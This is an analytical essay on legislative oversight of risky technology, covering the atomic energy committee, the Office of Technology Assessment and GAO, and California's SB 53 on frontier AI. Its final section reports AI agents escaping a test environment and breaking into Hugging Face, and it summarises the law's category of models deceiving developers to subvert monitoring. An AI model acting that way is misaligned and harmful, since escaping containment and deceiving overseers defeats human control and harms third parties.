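The committee grew very close to the officials it oversaw. In 1960 one of its members, Craig Hosmer, complained that nobody quite knew which policies were the committee's to decide and which were the AEC's. Symington was disturbed by the influence that Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear navy, had within the committee. Other members of Congress could not easily object, because they received one bill and one report instead of the usual rival versions from two chambers, and they lacked the secret information needed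 to question either. Green and Rosenthal described the committee as largely autonomous and exempt from direct accountability to Congress.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's position weakened when the public began to worry about reactor safety. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation and research to separate bodies. Two years later Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and in 1977 Congress abolished the committee. The U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter now gives its right to be kept fully and currently informed to the committees that took over its work.

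The Joint Committee does well on three of the five questions, those about evidence, triggers and means. It heard of decisions early, proposed decisions prompted its reviews, and it could use laws and money to get its way. It does worse on the question of which failure it was supposed to prevent. The lawmakers of 1946 feared leaked secrets and a commission with too much power, and the committee kept watching for those while reactor accidents and the spread of weapons became more pressing. It does worst on accountability, because almost nobody could check its work.

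### Dahl's argument about guardianship

In 1953, when the Joint Committee was seven years old, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl considered it scarcely debatable that democratic processes were failing on atomic energy, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). He partly blamed secrecy, but suspected that the public would be unable to understand the choices even without secrecy.

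Dahl returned to the problem in the book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival But Democracy* quotes its central distinction, between delegating authority and alienating it, or giving it away. People delegate when they understand enough to set the terms on which somebody else decides. If they don't understand even the terms, they have lost control, and elections become the outward form of what Dahl calls a "de facto regime of guardianship". An advocate of guardians can build on this:

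1. Decisions about nuclear weapons affect everyone and require knowledge that most citizens lack.
2. Most citizens also know too little to set the terms of delegation or to tell whether experts have kept to them.
3. A small group therefore already rules in this field, whatever the constitution says.
4. Voters chose some members of that group for their skill at winning elections, and did not choose the rest at all.
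5. It would be better to select rulers openly for their technical knowledge, their moral understanding and their commitment to the public good.

Dahl takes the case seriously. His lecture *Las armas nucleares* (1985), drawn from the book, traces the idea through Plato, Confucius and Lenin's vanguard party. Brutal regimes have used the idea as an excuse, but he does not think this refutes it, because democratic ideas would fail the same test.

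Dahl's first reply is that nuclear policy is full of moral choices. Is it permissible to threaten a war that it would be monstrous to fight? If Soviet missiles were already on their way, what purpose would firing back serve? Might surrender ever be better than continuing? Engineers and generals have no special training in such questions, and Dahl suspects that their work may dull their moral sense. The guardians could study ethics too, but Dahl doubts that any single discipline combines the moral and technical understanding that ruling requires. To test anyone who claims to have mastered such a discipline, he suggests asking them for policies in a dozen fields and letting experts in each field mark the answers.

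He also denies that choices about risk have expert answers, and borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government adopts one of two programmes. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody, so both save 200 on average. Most people choose the first. When the psychologists described the same options in different words, most chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

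For nuclear strategy, Dahl imagines a choice between a smaller chance of a war that kills virtually everyone in the country and a larger chance of one that kills about a quarter. He gives no exact probabilities, but suppose they are 2% and 8%. The expected share of the population killed is then the same:

0.02 × 1 = 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02

Physicists and generals might help to estimate the 2% and the 8%, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge whether the end of a country is more than four times as bad as the loss of a quarter of its people. This is a good reason not to give experts the final word, but it does not show that voters would choose wisely, and voters are just as easily swayed by how the question is worded.

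Experts also have interests and loyalties. The mathematician John Kemeny, who led the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island reactor accident, met distinguished scientists whose views on nuclear power bordered on religious belief. Dahl quotes him and asks what could keep guardians honest. A democratic public can take back authority it has delegated, but guardians would hold theirs permanently, so only a revolution could remove them. Subordinates tend to tell unchecked rulers what they think the rulers want to hear. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to select, train and dismiss guardians.

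Dahl objects to power that the public cannot take back. An expert agency is not a guardian in this sense if a legislature can question and abolish it, as Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, and if legislators understand enough to judge it.

He is less convincing when he says that democratic mistakes at least teach people something, because people learn little from a war that destroys their country. Guardians would have the same problem, though, and their subordinates would be more likely to hide near misses that the guardians could have learned from.

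### Dahl's concessions and proposals

Dahl concedes that most citizens lack the necessary knowledge and that Americans had given up control over nuclear weapons, and he finds it far from clear how they could recover it. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, Dahl (1987) adds that better leaders would not be enough, because they would not make the public more competent.

Dahl proposes a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens, who would spend a year on one issue, meeting mainly by telecommunications. Scholars would advise them, and at the end of the year the citizens would rank the main options. They could not make law, but officials who disagreed with them would have to explain why. Dahl also wants information on public issues to be available to everyone at several levels of difficulty and checked by commissions of scholars. Professional associations, rather than the government,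 would appoint the scholars. Even so, he worries that he may have reintroduced guardianship, or rule by experts.

Foreign Policy In Focus dismissed these ideas as tweaking because the weapons would still exist. They do look like a weak remedy for nuclear command, since a panel that deliberates for a year can't affect a decision made in minutes. Such a panel could help decide in advance what a president may do, if citizens deliberate well enough. Later experiments have tested whether they can.

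### Scarry's charge against nuclear command

The Joint Committee oversaw how the United States developed and built its nuclear weapons, but it had no say in whether a president used them. Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that this decision is now entirely outside democratic control. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) explains her argument. Scarry calls nuclear arms "out-of-ratio" weapons because a few people can use them to kill millions. "We got rid of Congress and the citizens", she says, because Congress once had to declare war and large numbers of citizens had to agree to fight, while a missile can be launched without either.

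By Scarry's count, presidents had considered using nuclear weapons on at least nine occasions. The public knew of only one at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned of the others 30 or 40 years later. Scarry wants the weapons abolished. Until then, she thinks a president who goes to war without a declaration from Congress should face impeachment. She also suggests that presidents could report each year how often they had considered a nuclear option.

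"Bomb Control" (2015), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, found Scarry's choice between the constitution and the bomb too simple. By then the world's stockpile had fallen from more than 60,000 warheads in the late 1980s to about 10,000, largely through the kind of arms control that Scarry plays down. The pressure to decide within minutes comes mostly from land-based missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. If the United States took those missiles off high alert, a president would have hours or days to consult Congress, and U.S. submarines could still retaliate.

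Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) is the most careful test of Scarry's claim. It separates the limits that nuclear weapons impose on any democracy from those that governments have chosen. Sole presidential authority is partly a choice. According to a 1985 American estimate, the president would have had two or three days to consider using nuclear weapons first if Soviet forces attacked Europe, enough time to consult some legislators. Much of the secrecy is also a choice. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, far too long for voters to punish the officials responsible, and The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* reports that secrecy helped France expose thousands of civilians in Polynesia to radiation from its tests.

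Other limits are inherent. Once missiles are in flight, nobody can reverse the decision, and a large war might leave no voters or courts to hold anyone responsible. People in other countries also can't vote on a war that would starve them. So van Buuren agrees with Scarry that nuclear weapons and democracy are incompatible, but thinks governments could make nuclear policy considerably more democratic. That seems the better conclusion, because it allows some reforms before nuclear weapons are abolished.

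### The quarrel over existential risk research

A version of Dahl's dispute has since arisen among researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or irreversible collapse. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm, for example by encouraging dangerous emergency measures. They object most to the field's most influential framework, which they call the techno-utopian approach. In the paper's 2024 version, they argue that this approach ties the definition of existential risk to utilitarianism and to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Most people do not share that outlook.

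Some longtermists count a permanent failure to reach humanity's technological potential as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a country that voted never to build superintelligence might be helping to cause an existential catastrophe, though its voters would think they were avoiding one.

The field also depends on very few donors. According to Cremer and Kemp, the foundation Open Philanthropy had awarded $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of them were about existential risk. The two researchers said they had lost friends and mentors in arguments over whether to publish, and that one disagreement was about whether funders would turn against them. Their account is evidence of dependence on donors, but it doesn't show that any donor retaliated.

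Some readers replied that the paper repeatedly treated the techno-utopian approach as mistaken without arguing the point. Defenders answered that the paper used the approach as an example of how moral values become embedded in analysis, and did not set out to refute it. Both could be right, but that would still leave open whether the field's estimates of risk were wrong.

People can reject longtermism and still take the risk from AI seriously. A 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive would mean about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Longtermist values would mainly justify giving up more to reduce that chance. The public has a strong claim to decide how much to give up, but a weaker claim to decide whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%.

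Researchers who publish an estimate are not guardians by Dahl's definition. They would come closer to being guardians if officials acted on their estimates and nobody outside the same small group could check them. For that reason, Cremer and Kemp's call for a wider range of definitions and methods is useful even to someone who disagrees with them about utilitarianism.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

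In 1946 the government owned the plants, laboratories and secrets of the atomic bomb, so Congress could obtain the facts by giving orders to a single agency. Private companies build frontier AI, so a committee with the old right to be "fully and currently informed" by an agency would learn only what the companies had told that agency, unless the law also required the companies to disclose more. The committee would also lack the Joint Committee's power over budgets, because the companies get their money from investors and customers. It would need some other means of control, such as a licence that an agency could suspend.

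A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can weigh, whereas a trained AI model is a set of files that a thief can copy. Training a frontier model still takes a very large number of specialised chips, so governments have a better chance of controlling development than of recalling a model whose files have spread.

Other differences favour democracy. The Joint Committee could dominate its subject partly because few other members of Congress knew or cared much about it. AI affects schools, hospitals, jobs and the armed forces, so other committees are unlikely to leave it to one committee of eighteen members. Their involvement would make oversight slower and more repetitive, but also harder to capture. Citizens can also try many AI models for themselves, whereas they had no independent way to examine the nuclear arsenal.

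The most important decisions in AI are also usually slower than a missile launch. Companies plan large training runs and major releases well in advance, which leaves time for outside review. Scarry's problem would return if a government let AI systems answer an attack within seconds, or if a company used a model internally to make rapid changes that nobody outside the company could see. Many of the people at risk would live in countries with no vote on these decisions, as with nuclear fallout.

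Several lessons from the Joint Committee still apply despite these differences. Overseers need to hear about a decision while they can still change it, and they need cleared staff who can understand the information. A formal right to be informed is not enough. In the 1970s, Congress gave its intelligence committees the same right as the Joint Committee, to be kept "fully and currently informed", but in 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional.

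A body that promotes AI should not also judge its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power, and its overseers were enthusiasts as well. One committee also should not hold all the evidence. An AI committee of the kind proposed in 2026 could share its files with a second committee in each house, let outside scientists with clearances challenge its conclusions, and set dates for publishing what it had kept secret. Companies would object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. That objection would be reasonable for details that would help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but test results and reports of failures rarely need the same protection.

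Congress could not recreate every power the Joint Committee had. When Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a similar committee for intelligence, the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* objected that Congress may investigate and legislate, but control of an executive department belongs to the executive. The Supreme Court took a similar view of one important power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), ruling that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a resolution that never goes to the president. Congress can still require an agency to give notice of a decision and wait before acting on it. For example, it could require an AI agency to give a committee 30 days' notice before approving the release of a dangerous model, but Congress would have to pass a law to stop the release against the agency's wishes.

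## The Office of Technology Assessment and where legislators get expertise

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had its own expert staff, but in the 1960s most members of Congress had to rely on the executive branch when they voted on technical questions. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees were taking advice from the same scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money on it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that studied new technologies for any committee that asked. According to the agency's *The OTA Legacy*, OTA closed on September 29, 1995, after Congress stopped funding it.

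### How the office worked

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, last updated in 2020, describes OTA's structure in detail. A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives governed the agency. The two parties had equal numbers of seats regardless of which held the majority, and the chair alternated between the two houses. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Executive agencies had to give OTA any information it requested.

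OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $40,000 for each member of Congress. From 1985 the law limited it to 143 employees, but OTA reported a staff of about 200, probably because it counted temporary specialists and contractors. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* describes how a major study proceeded:

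1. A committee chair requested it, usually together with the committee's senior member from the other party.
2. OTA's staff checked that they had the resources and that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The board then decided whether to go ahead.
3. OTA assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times. It looked for people who disagreed and didn't ask them to reach a consensus.
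4. Staff and contractors did the research and writing, and outside experts reviewed the draft.
5. The director approved the report and the board authorised its release. The committee received it first, every member of Congress got a summary, and then OTA published it.

The office's reports set out options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this practice, arguing that members of Congress often don't want to be told what to do. It also fits Dahl's idea of delegation, since legislators delegated the analysis but made the decisions themselves.

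### A study of lie detectors

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs (lie detectors) much more widely to stop officials from leaking secrets. A presidential directive in March let agencies require employees to take the test during a leak investigation and penalise those who refused. The Defense Department also planned routine tests for people with access to certain secrets. Jack Brooks, the Democratic chair of the House Committee on Government Operations, had asked OTA in February to review the science, and the committee's senior Republican supported the request. OTA presented its findings in October.

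The Office of Technology Assessment found ten field studies and fourteen simulations of polygraph testing that met minimum scientific standards. In the field studies, examiners correctly identified 86.3% of guilty people on average but wrongly judged 19.1% of innocent people deceptive, though that rate ranged from 0 to 75% across studies. OTA concluded that no single number could describe the test's accuracy. All the studies concerned investigations of specific crimes. Hardly any research covered routine screening, a large part of what the administration wanted to expand.

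Screening also runs into an arithmetical problem. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 leaks secrets, and that the test is right 95% of the time for leakers and innocent people alike. Among those who fail the test, the share who really are leakers is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. Roughly 50 innocent people would fail for every leaker caught. Even a test that was right 99% of the time would wrongly accuse ten people for each leaker. A legislator who heard only that the test was "95% accurate" would probably expect something very different. The same calculation applies to an alarm that watches AI systems for rare misbehaviour, so the overseers of AI will need somebody to explain it to them too.

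A month after the hearing, the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983) cited the study and urged the administration to drop its plans. Six Republicans on the committee dissented. It is hard to say how much OTA changed anyone's mind, because the committee had already opposed most polygraph testing in 1965 and 1976, and Brooks had secured a delay to the Pentagon's plans before OTA finished its work.

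OTA's polygraph study had a clearer effect in 1988, when Congress banned private employers from using polygraphs on most job applicants and from testing workers at random. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants* reported that the Senate passed the bill 68 to 24. Edward Kennedy, one of its chief sponsors, cited OTA for the claim that 25% of examiners' conclusions were wrong, although OTA had declined to give any such figure in 1983. Congress thus used OTA's evidence in a simplified form, and it did so to protect private-sector workers. The law exempted government employers, whose use of polygraphs had prompted the study.

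### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own agencies. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, admitted that OTA had done a good job but argued that it duplicated the work of other agencies, mainly the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes.

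Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, that CRS was busy with members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts. Some Republicans also wanted to save OTA's work. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its analysts to CRS and cutting their budget by about a third, but Congress did not adopt the plan.

The charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work looks weak in hindsight. Congress asked the National Academies, a group of private scientific bodies, for more studies after OTA closed, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. GAO did not complete a pilot technology assessment until 2002. If other agencies had already been doing OTA's work, Congress would not have had to rebuild that capacity.

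Critics had a stronger case about speed. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said in 2001 that OTA's reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Walker was not neutral, since he had dissented from the polygraph report, but some of OTA's supporters made the same complaint. A full assessment could take 18 months or more. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase, so a study of what AI agents can do might be badly out of date on publication. OTA could work faster when it had to, and it finished the polygraph review in about eight months. It also gave briefings and testimony during longer studies.

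The accusation of bias did the most lasting damage. In one study, OTA doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles would work. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of trying to discredit the project. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director stood by the study, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence as well. In the same paper, Heritage said OTA's quality controls were as careful as those of its sister agencies.

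Even if the missile study was sound, Republicans had some reason to feel that OTA served the Democrats. Democrats controlled the House and chaired all its committees from OTA's founding until January 1995, nine months before it closed. Until then, a Republican representative who wanted a study had to persuade a Democratic chair, the board or the director to request it, and the parties' equal seats on the board only partly made up for that.

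Richard Sclove, writing for the Wilson Center, a research institute, objected instead that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because analysts make value judgments when they decide what to study and which effects to count. He also thought it had never found a way to bring in the informed views of laypeople. One former staff member called the suggestion that OTA lacked public participation "outrageous", and nearly 5,000 outsiders did take part in its panels and workshops each year. However, most of them seem to have been specialists or representatives of organised groups, so their participation doesn't really answer Sclove's criticism about laypeople.

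Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive OTA by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final spending law left the money out. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* notes lingering doubts, particularly among conservatives, about whether OTA's model worked and about its political baggage.

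### Who advises Congress now

GAO is the closest thing OTA has to a successor. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has since grown (GAO, *Science and Technology*, 2025). By March 2025 the team had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in a single year, and 41 of its staff had doctorates.

| | OTA | GAO's science and technology team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 143 employees by law, about 200 by its own count | 49 in 2019, a projected 175 in 2025 |
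| Who directs it | A board of 12 legislators, half from each party | The head of GAO |
| Output | About 750 documents of all kinds in 23 years | 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025 |
| Other duties | Very few | Auditing federal science programmes, advising on engineering costs |
| Funding | Its own item in the budget | A share of GAO's budget |

On paper, Congress has roughly replaced the staff it lost. The GAO team has also assessed the possible effects of generative AI. But the team is a small part of GAO and depends on its finances, and GAO has been in a political fight that has little to do with technology. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office replies that GAO has no authority over it.

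MeriTalk reported in 2025 that a proposed cut would have eliminated at least 2,200 jobs at GAO, 63% of its workforce, and reversed the growth of its scientific expertise. GAO avoided that cut, but its funding stayed flat while its costs rose. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) asked for $860 million, which would still leave GAO with about 10% fewer staff than in late 2024. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reports that almost 200 people had left, with especially heavy losses in the information technology group.

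In May 2026 a House committee proposed cutting GAO by 25%. Heller (2026) reports in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that a Senate draft in November offered the full $860 million, and that GAO has had no permanent head since 2025. OTA's separate budget made it easy to abolish, but a team inside GAO can lose staff because of a dispute unrelated to its work.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* contrasts the rapid answers of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) with OTA's deeper technical analysis. CRS can tell a member by the end of the week what a bill would do, which is often more useful than a long study. Scientific societies and nonprofits also pay for specialists to work in congressional offices, usually for about a year. These fellows bring recent knowledge, but they leave just as they are learning how Congress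 works, and their sponsors may have views on the legislation.

Committee staff probably matter most, because they draft bills and prepare questions for hearings. Their number fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress had asked to study the problem, also found in 2019 that committees were holding 63% fewer hearings than in 1979 and 1980. It recommended a new office to help committees recruit scientific advisers, since more reports would be of little use to committees without the staff to read them.

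Nehls (2026), in *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR*, reports that a bill released on December 8 would give House committees nearly $320 million, up from the $216 million first proposed. Not all of that would go to staff, and a committee could spend it on investigators or press officers without hiring any engineers.

Other parliaments copied OTA and kept their versions. According to Common Dreams (2006), representatives of about 25 countries visited OTA in 1983 alone, and Britain and Germany later set up similar bodies. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates from 1989. It serves both houses, and members of both sit on its board alongside scientists. It is much smaller than OTA was and is best known for briefings of about four pages that outside experts review. Short briefings are easier to finish before a vote, though they can't examine a subject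 in as much depth as OTA's long reports did. Legislators also have less reason to close a small office, because doing so would save very little.

### Whether legislators use the expertise they are offered

Advisers are useful only if legislators listen to them. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested whether they do with a field experiment on AI policy. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each email also presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations, and webinar attendance.

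Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers considered the two equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control group had responded, about 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to stories. Presenting AI as an ethical or an economic issue made no difference.

LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more than those that meet for only a month or so a year, so the legislatures that most need outside expertise may be the worst at taking it up. However, offices in states without AI laws were more likely to respond than those in states with them. The Living Library dates the experiment to late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, so legislators may well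 react differently now that they use AI themselves and hear about it from lobbyists every week.

Since the emails differed in content, a difference in clicks is decent evidence that the content attracted attention. But an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator, and whoever clicked may not have read or believed what they found. Email openings would be an even weaker measure because senders usually detect them with a hidden image, which some email programs load automatically.

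Cosponsoring a bill is a more serious step, because the legislator takes a public position that opponents can use in the next election. Adam Zelizer's 2018 field experiment in a state legislature used cosponsorship to measure how members responded to policy information. But cosponsoring takes little effort, most bills never become law, and a member may sign as a favour to a colleague. The measure can also miss the effect of good advice, since an expert who explains why a bill won't work may persuade a legislator to leave it alone.

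Scott, Collier and colleagues, in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, ran a randomised trial that measured whether state legislators used research in public debate. Such use is closer to what OTA was for, though politicians can quote research to support a position they already held, as the House committee may have done with polygraphs. They also note earlier findings that policymakers are most likely to use evidence that is timely, relevant and brief, which puts an 18-month study at a disadvantage.

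These experiments can show that information gets legislators' attention and sometimes affects their behaviour, but not that it leads them to make better laws. Party loyalty may also limit what information can do. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a more recent project by Daniel Schiff and two colleagues, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states, asking how an issue that had seemed bipartisan might divide the parties. A survey can't settle whether advice would change anyone's vote, but if AI becomes a partisan issue, an expert office will find it harder to persuade both sides that it is neutral, as OTA did over missile defence.

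### Whether AI could supply the expertise

If Congress is short of analysts, AI models might do some of the analysis. This might help with what the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap." *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that government has been caught in this trap since the 1880s. Complicated technologies require expert agencies, but the more sophisticated an agency's work becomes, the harder it is for Congress, courts and voters to follow. During a case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Overseers check whether the agency followed the right procedure because they can't judge whether its decision was right.

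Regulatory procedure also takes time and labor. A recent revision of the federal limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. No committee has the staff to read all of that. An AI model could search the comments, explain the technical terms and identify the assumptions behind the agency's conclusion. A staff member could then ask whether the limit would have been different if one of the health estimates had been wrong.

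Examining such a record could take a few hours instead of months of specialist work. Small state legislatures would probably benefit most, because they have hardly any specialists. Congress also has more reason to want independent analysis than it did a year ago. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, so legislators may be less confident that an agency's advice is independent of the White House.

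Caputo proposes three safeguards for agencies that use AI. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions. They would have to repeat the rule-making process if an update to a system effectively changed a rule. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had properly audited its AI, not on its expertise alone. Congress could adopt similar records and audits for its own tools, since it would be odd to require them of agencies but not of the congressional staff who oversee those agencies.

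Caputo (2025) is more cautious in an earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* He compares an AI model with an expert agency, since either may know more than its overseers and pursue different aims. He suggests that some decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable, might have to stay with people or under close human supervision. An AI could research and propose the threshold at which a company must test a model more thoroughly, but an accountable person might still need to approve it.

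Courts also require agencies to give their real reasons for a decision, and Caputo would ask the same of AI. But a model can write a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a legislator without technical training would struggle to notice. Caputo hopes that researchers' methods for examining a model's internal workings and written reasoning will eventually reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's motives. He may be right, but overseers can't yet rely on those methods.

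Using AI models as a source of expertise poses a further problem when the subject is AI itself. Suppose a House committee uses a model from OpenAI to analyse OpenAI's safety report. The company trained the model, can change it overnight and could raise its price or withdraw it. Depending on the contract, the company might also see the committee's questions and learn what it was investigating. The model's analysis might be biased in OpenAI's favour, even if nobody there intended it. Even without that bias, the model might share a blind spot with the one under review, because both were trained on similar data.

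Congress could reduce this dependence by putting the same question to models from rival companies, although they might make the same mistakes. It could also download a publicly released model and run it on its own computers, so that no company saw the questions. GAO could plant known errors in old safety reports and count how many each model found, which would give a rough idea of when to trust each one.

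All of this takes people who understand AI. GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies about buying AI. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* reports that a shortage of data scientists and software engineers made it harder for these agencies to understand risks and assess vendors. GAO plans to use AI to speed up its own audits while its workforce shrinks. That might work for routine tasks, but the remaining staff need enough time and knowledge to catch the AI's mistakes.

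Even a model that can read a thousand pages in seconds can't examine test results that a developer has kept private. The 1972 law would be more useful here than a better model. If Congress revived OTA's board, seven of its twelve members could vote to subpoena the documents, although a company might well fight the subpoena in court.

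## California's frontier AI law and the July 2026 break-in

In September 2025, California became the first state to pass a statute on frontier AI safety, which requires AI developers to disclose information they had kept private. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials concluded that the law hadn't required OpenAI to report the break-in to them.

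### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the bill would have required companies to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and maintain a way to shut a model down. It would also have given them 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

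OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its concerns were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it that September. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The argument was reasonable, because a smaller, specialised model might be dangerous too. But it can't be the whole explanation for the veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. SB 53 imposes much weaker requirements on the companies, with no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. KQED reports that Newsom signed it only after its supporters had softened it to overcome industry opposition.

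### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If 10,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would need

10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a developer can't escape the law by shifting computation out of pretraining. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

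SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

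Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks, including when they use a model internally. They choose their own thresholds but must comply with the framework they publish. They can weaken it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. SB 53 would not stop them from doing so again.

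When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

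Frontier developers of any size have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
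2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the law, or about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous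 internal channel for reporting concerns.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company liable to pay.

### SB 53 and the five questions

SB 53 clearly defines the failure it is meant to prevent, using numbers a court can apply, such as 50 people and $1 billion. Its provisions on evidence are weaker. Companies assess their own models, write the summaries, and are the first to judge whether an incident is reportable. The law gives no state body the right to test a model or inspect a company.

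The law's triggers, training computation and revenue, are fairly easy to check, but they lead only to paperwork. No test result requires a developer to stop unless the developer's own framework says so, and three of the four kinds of incident count only if someone has already been harmed. SB 53 also gives no one the power to halt a dangerous model. The emergency office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and the attorney general can seek the penalty.

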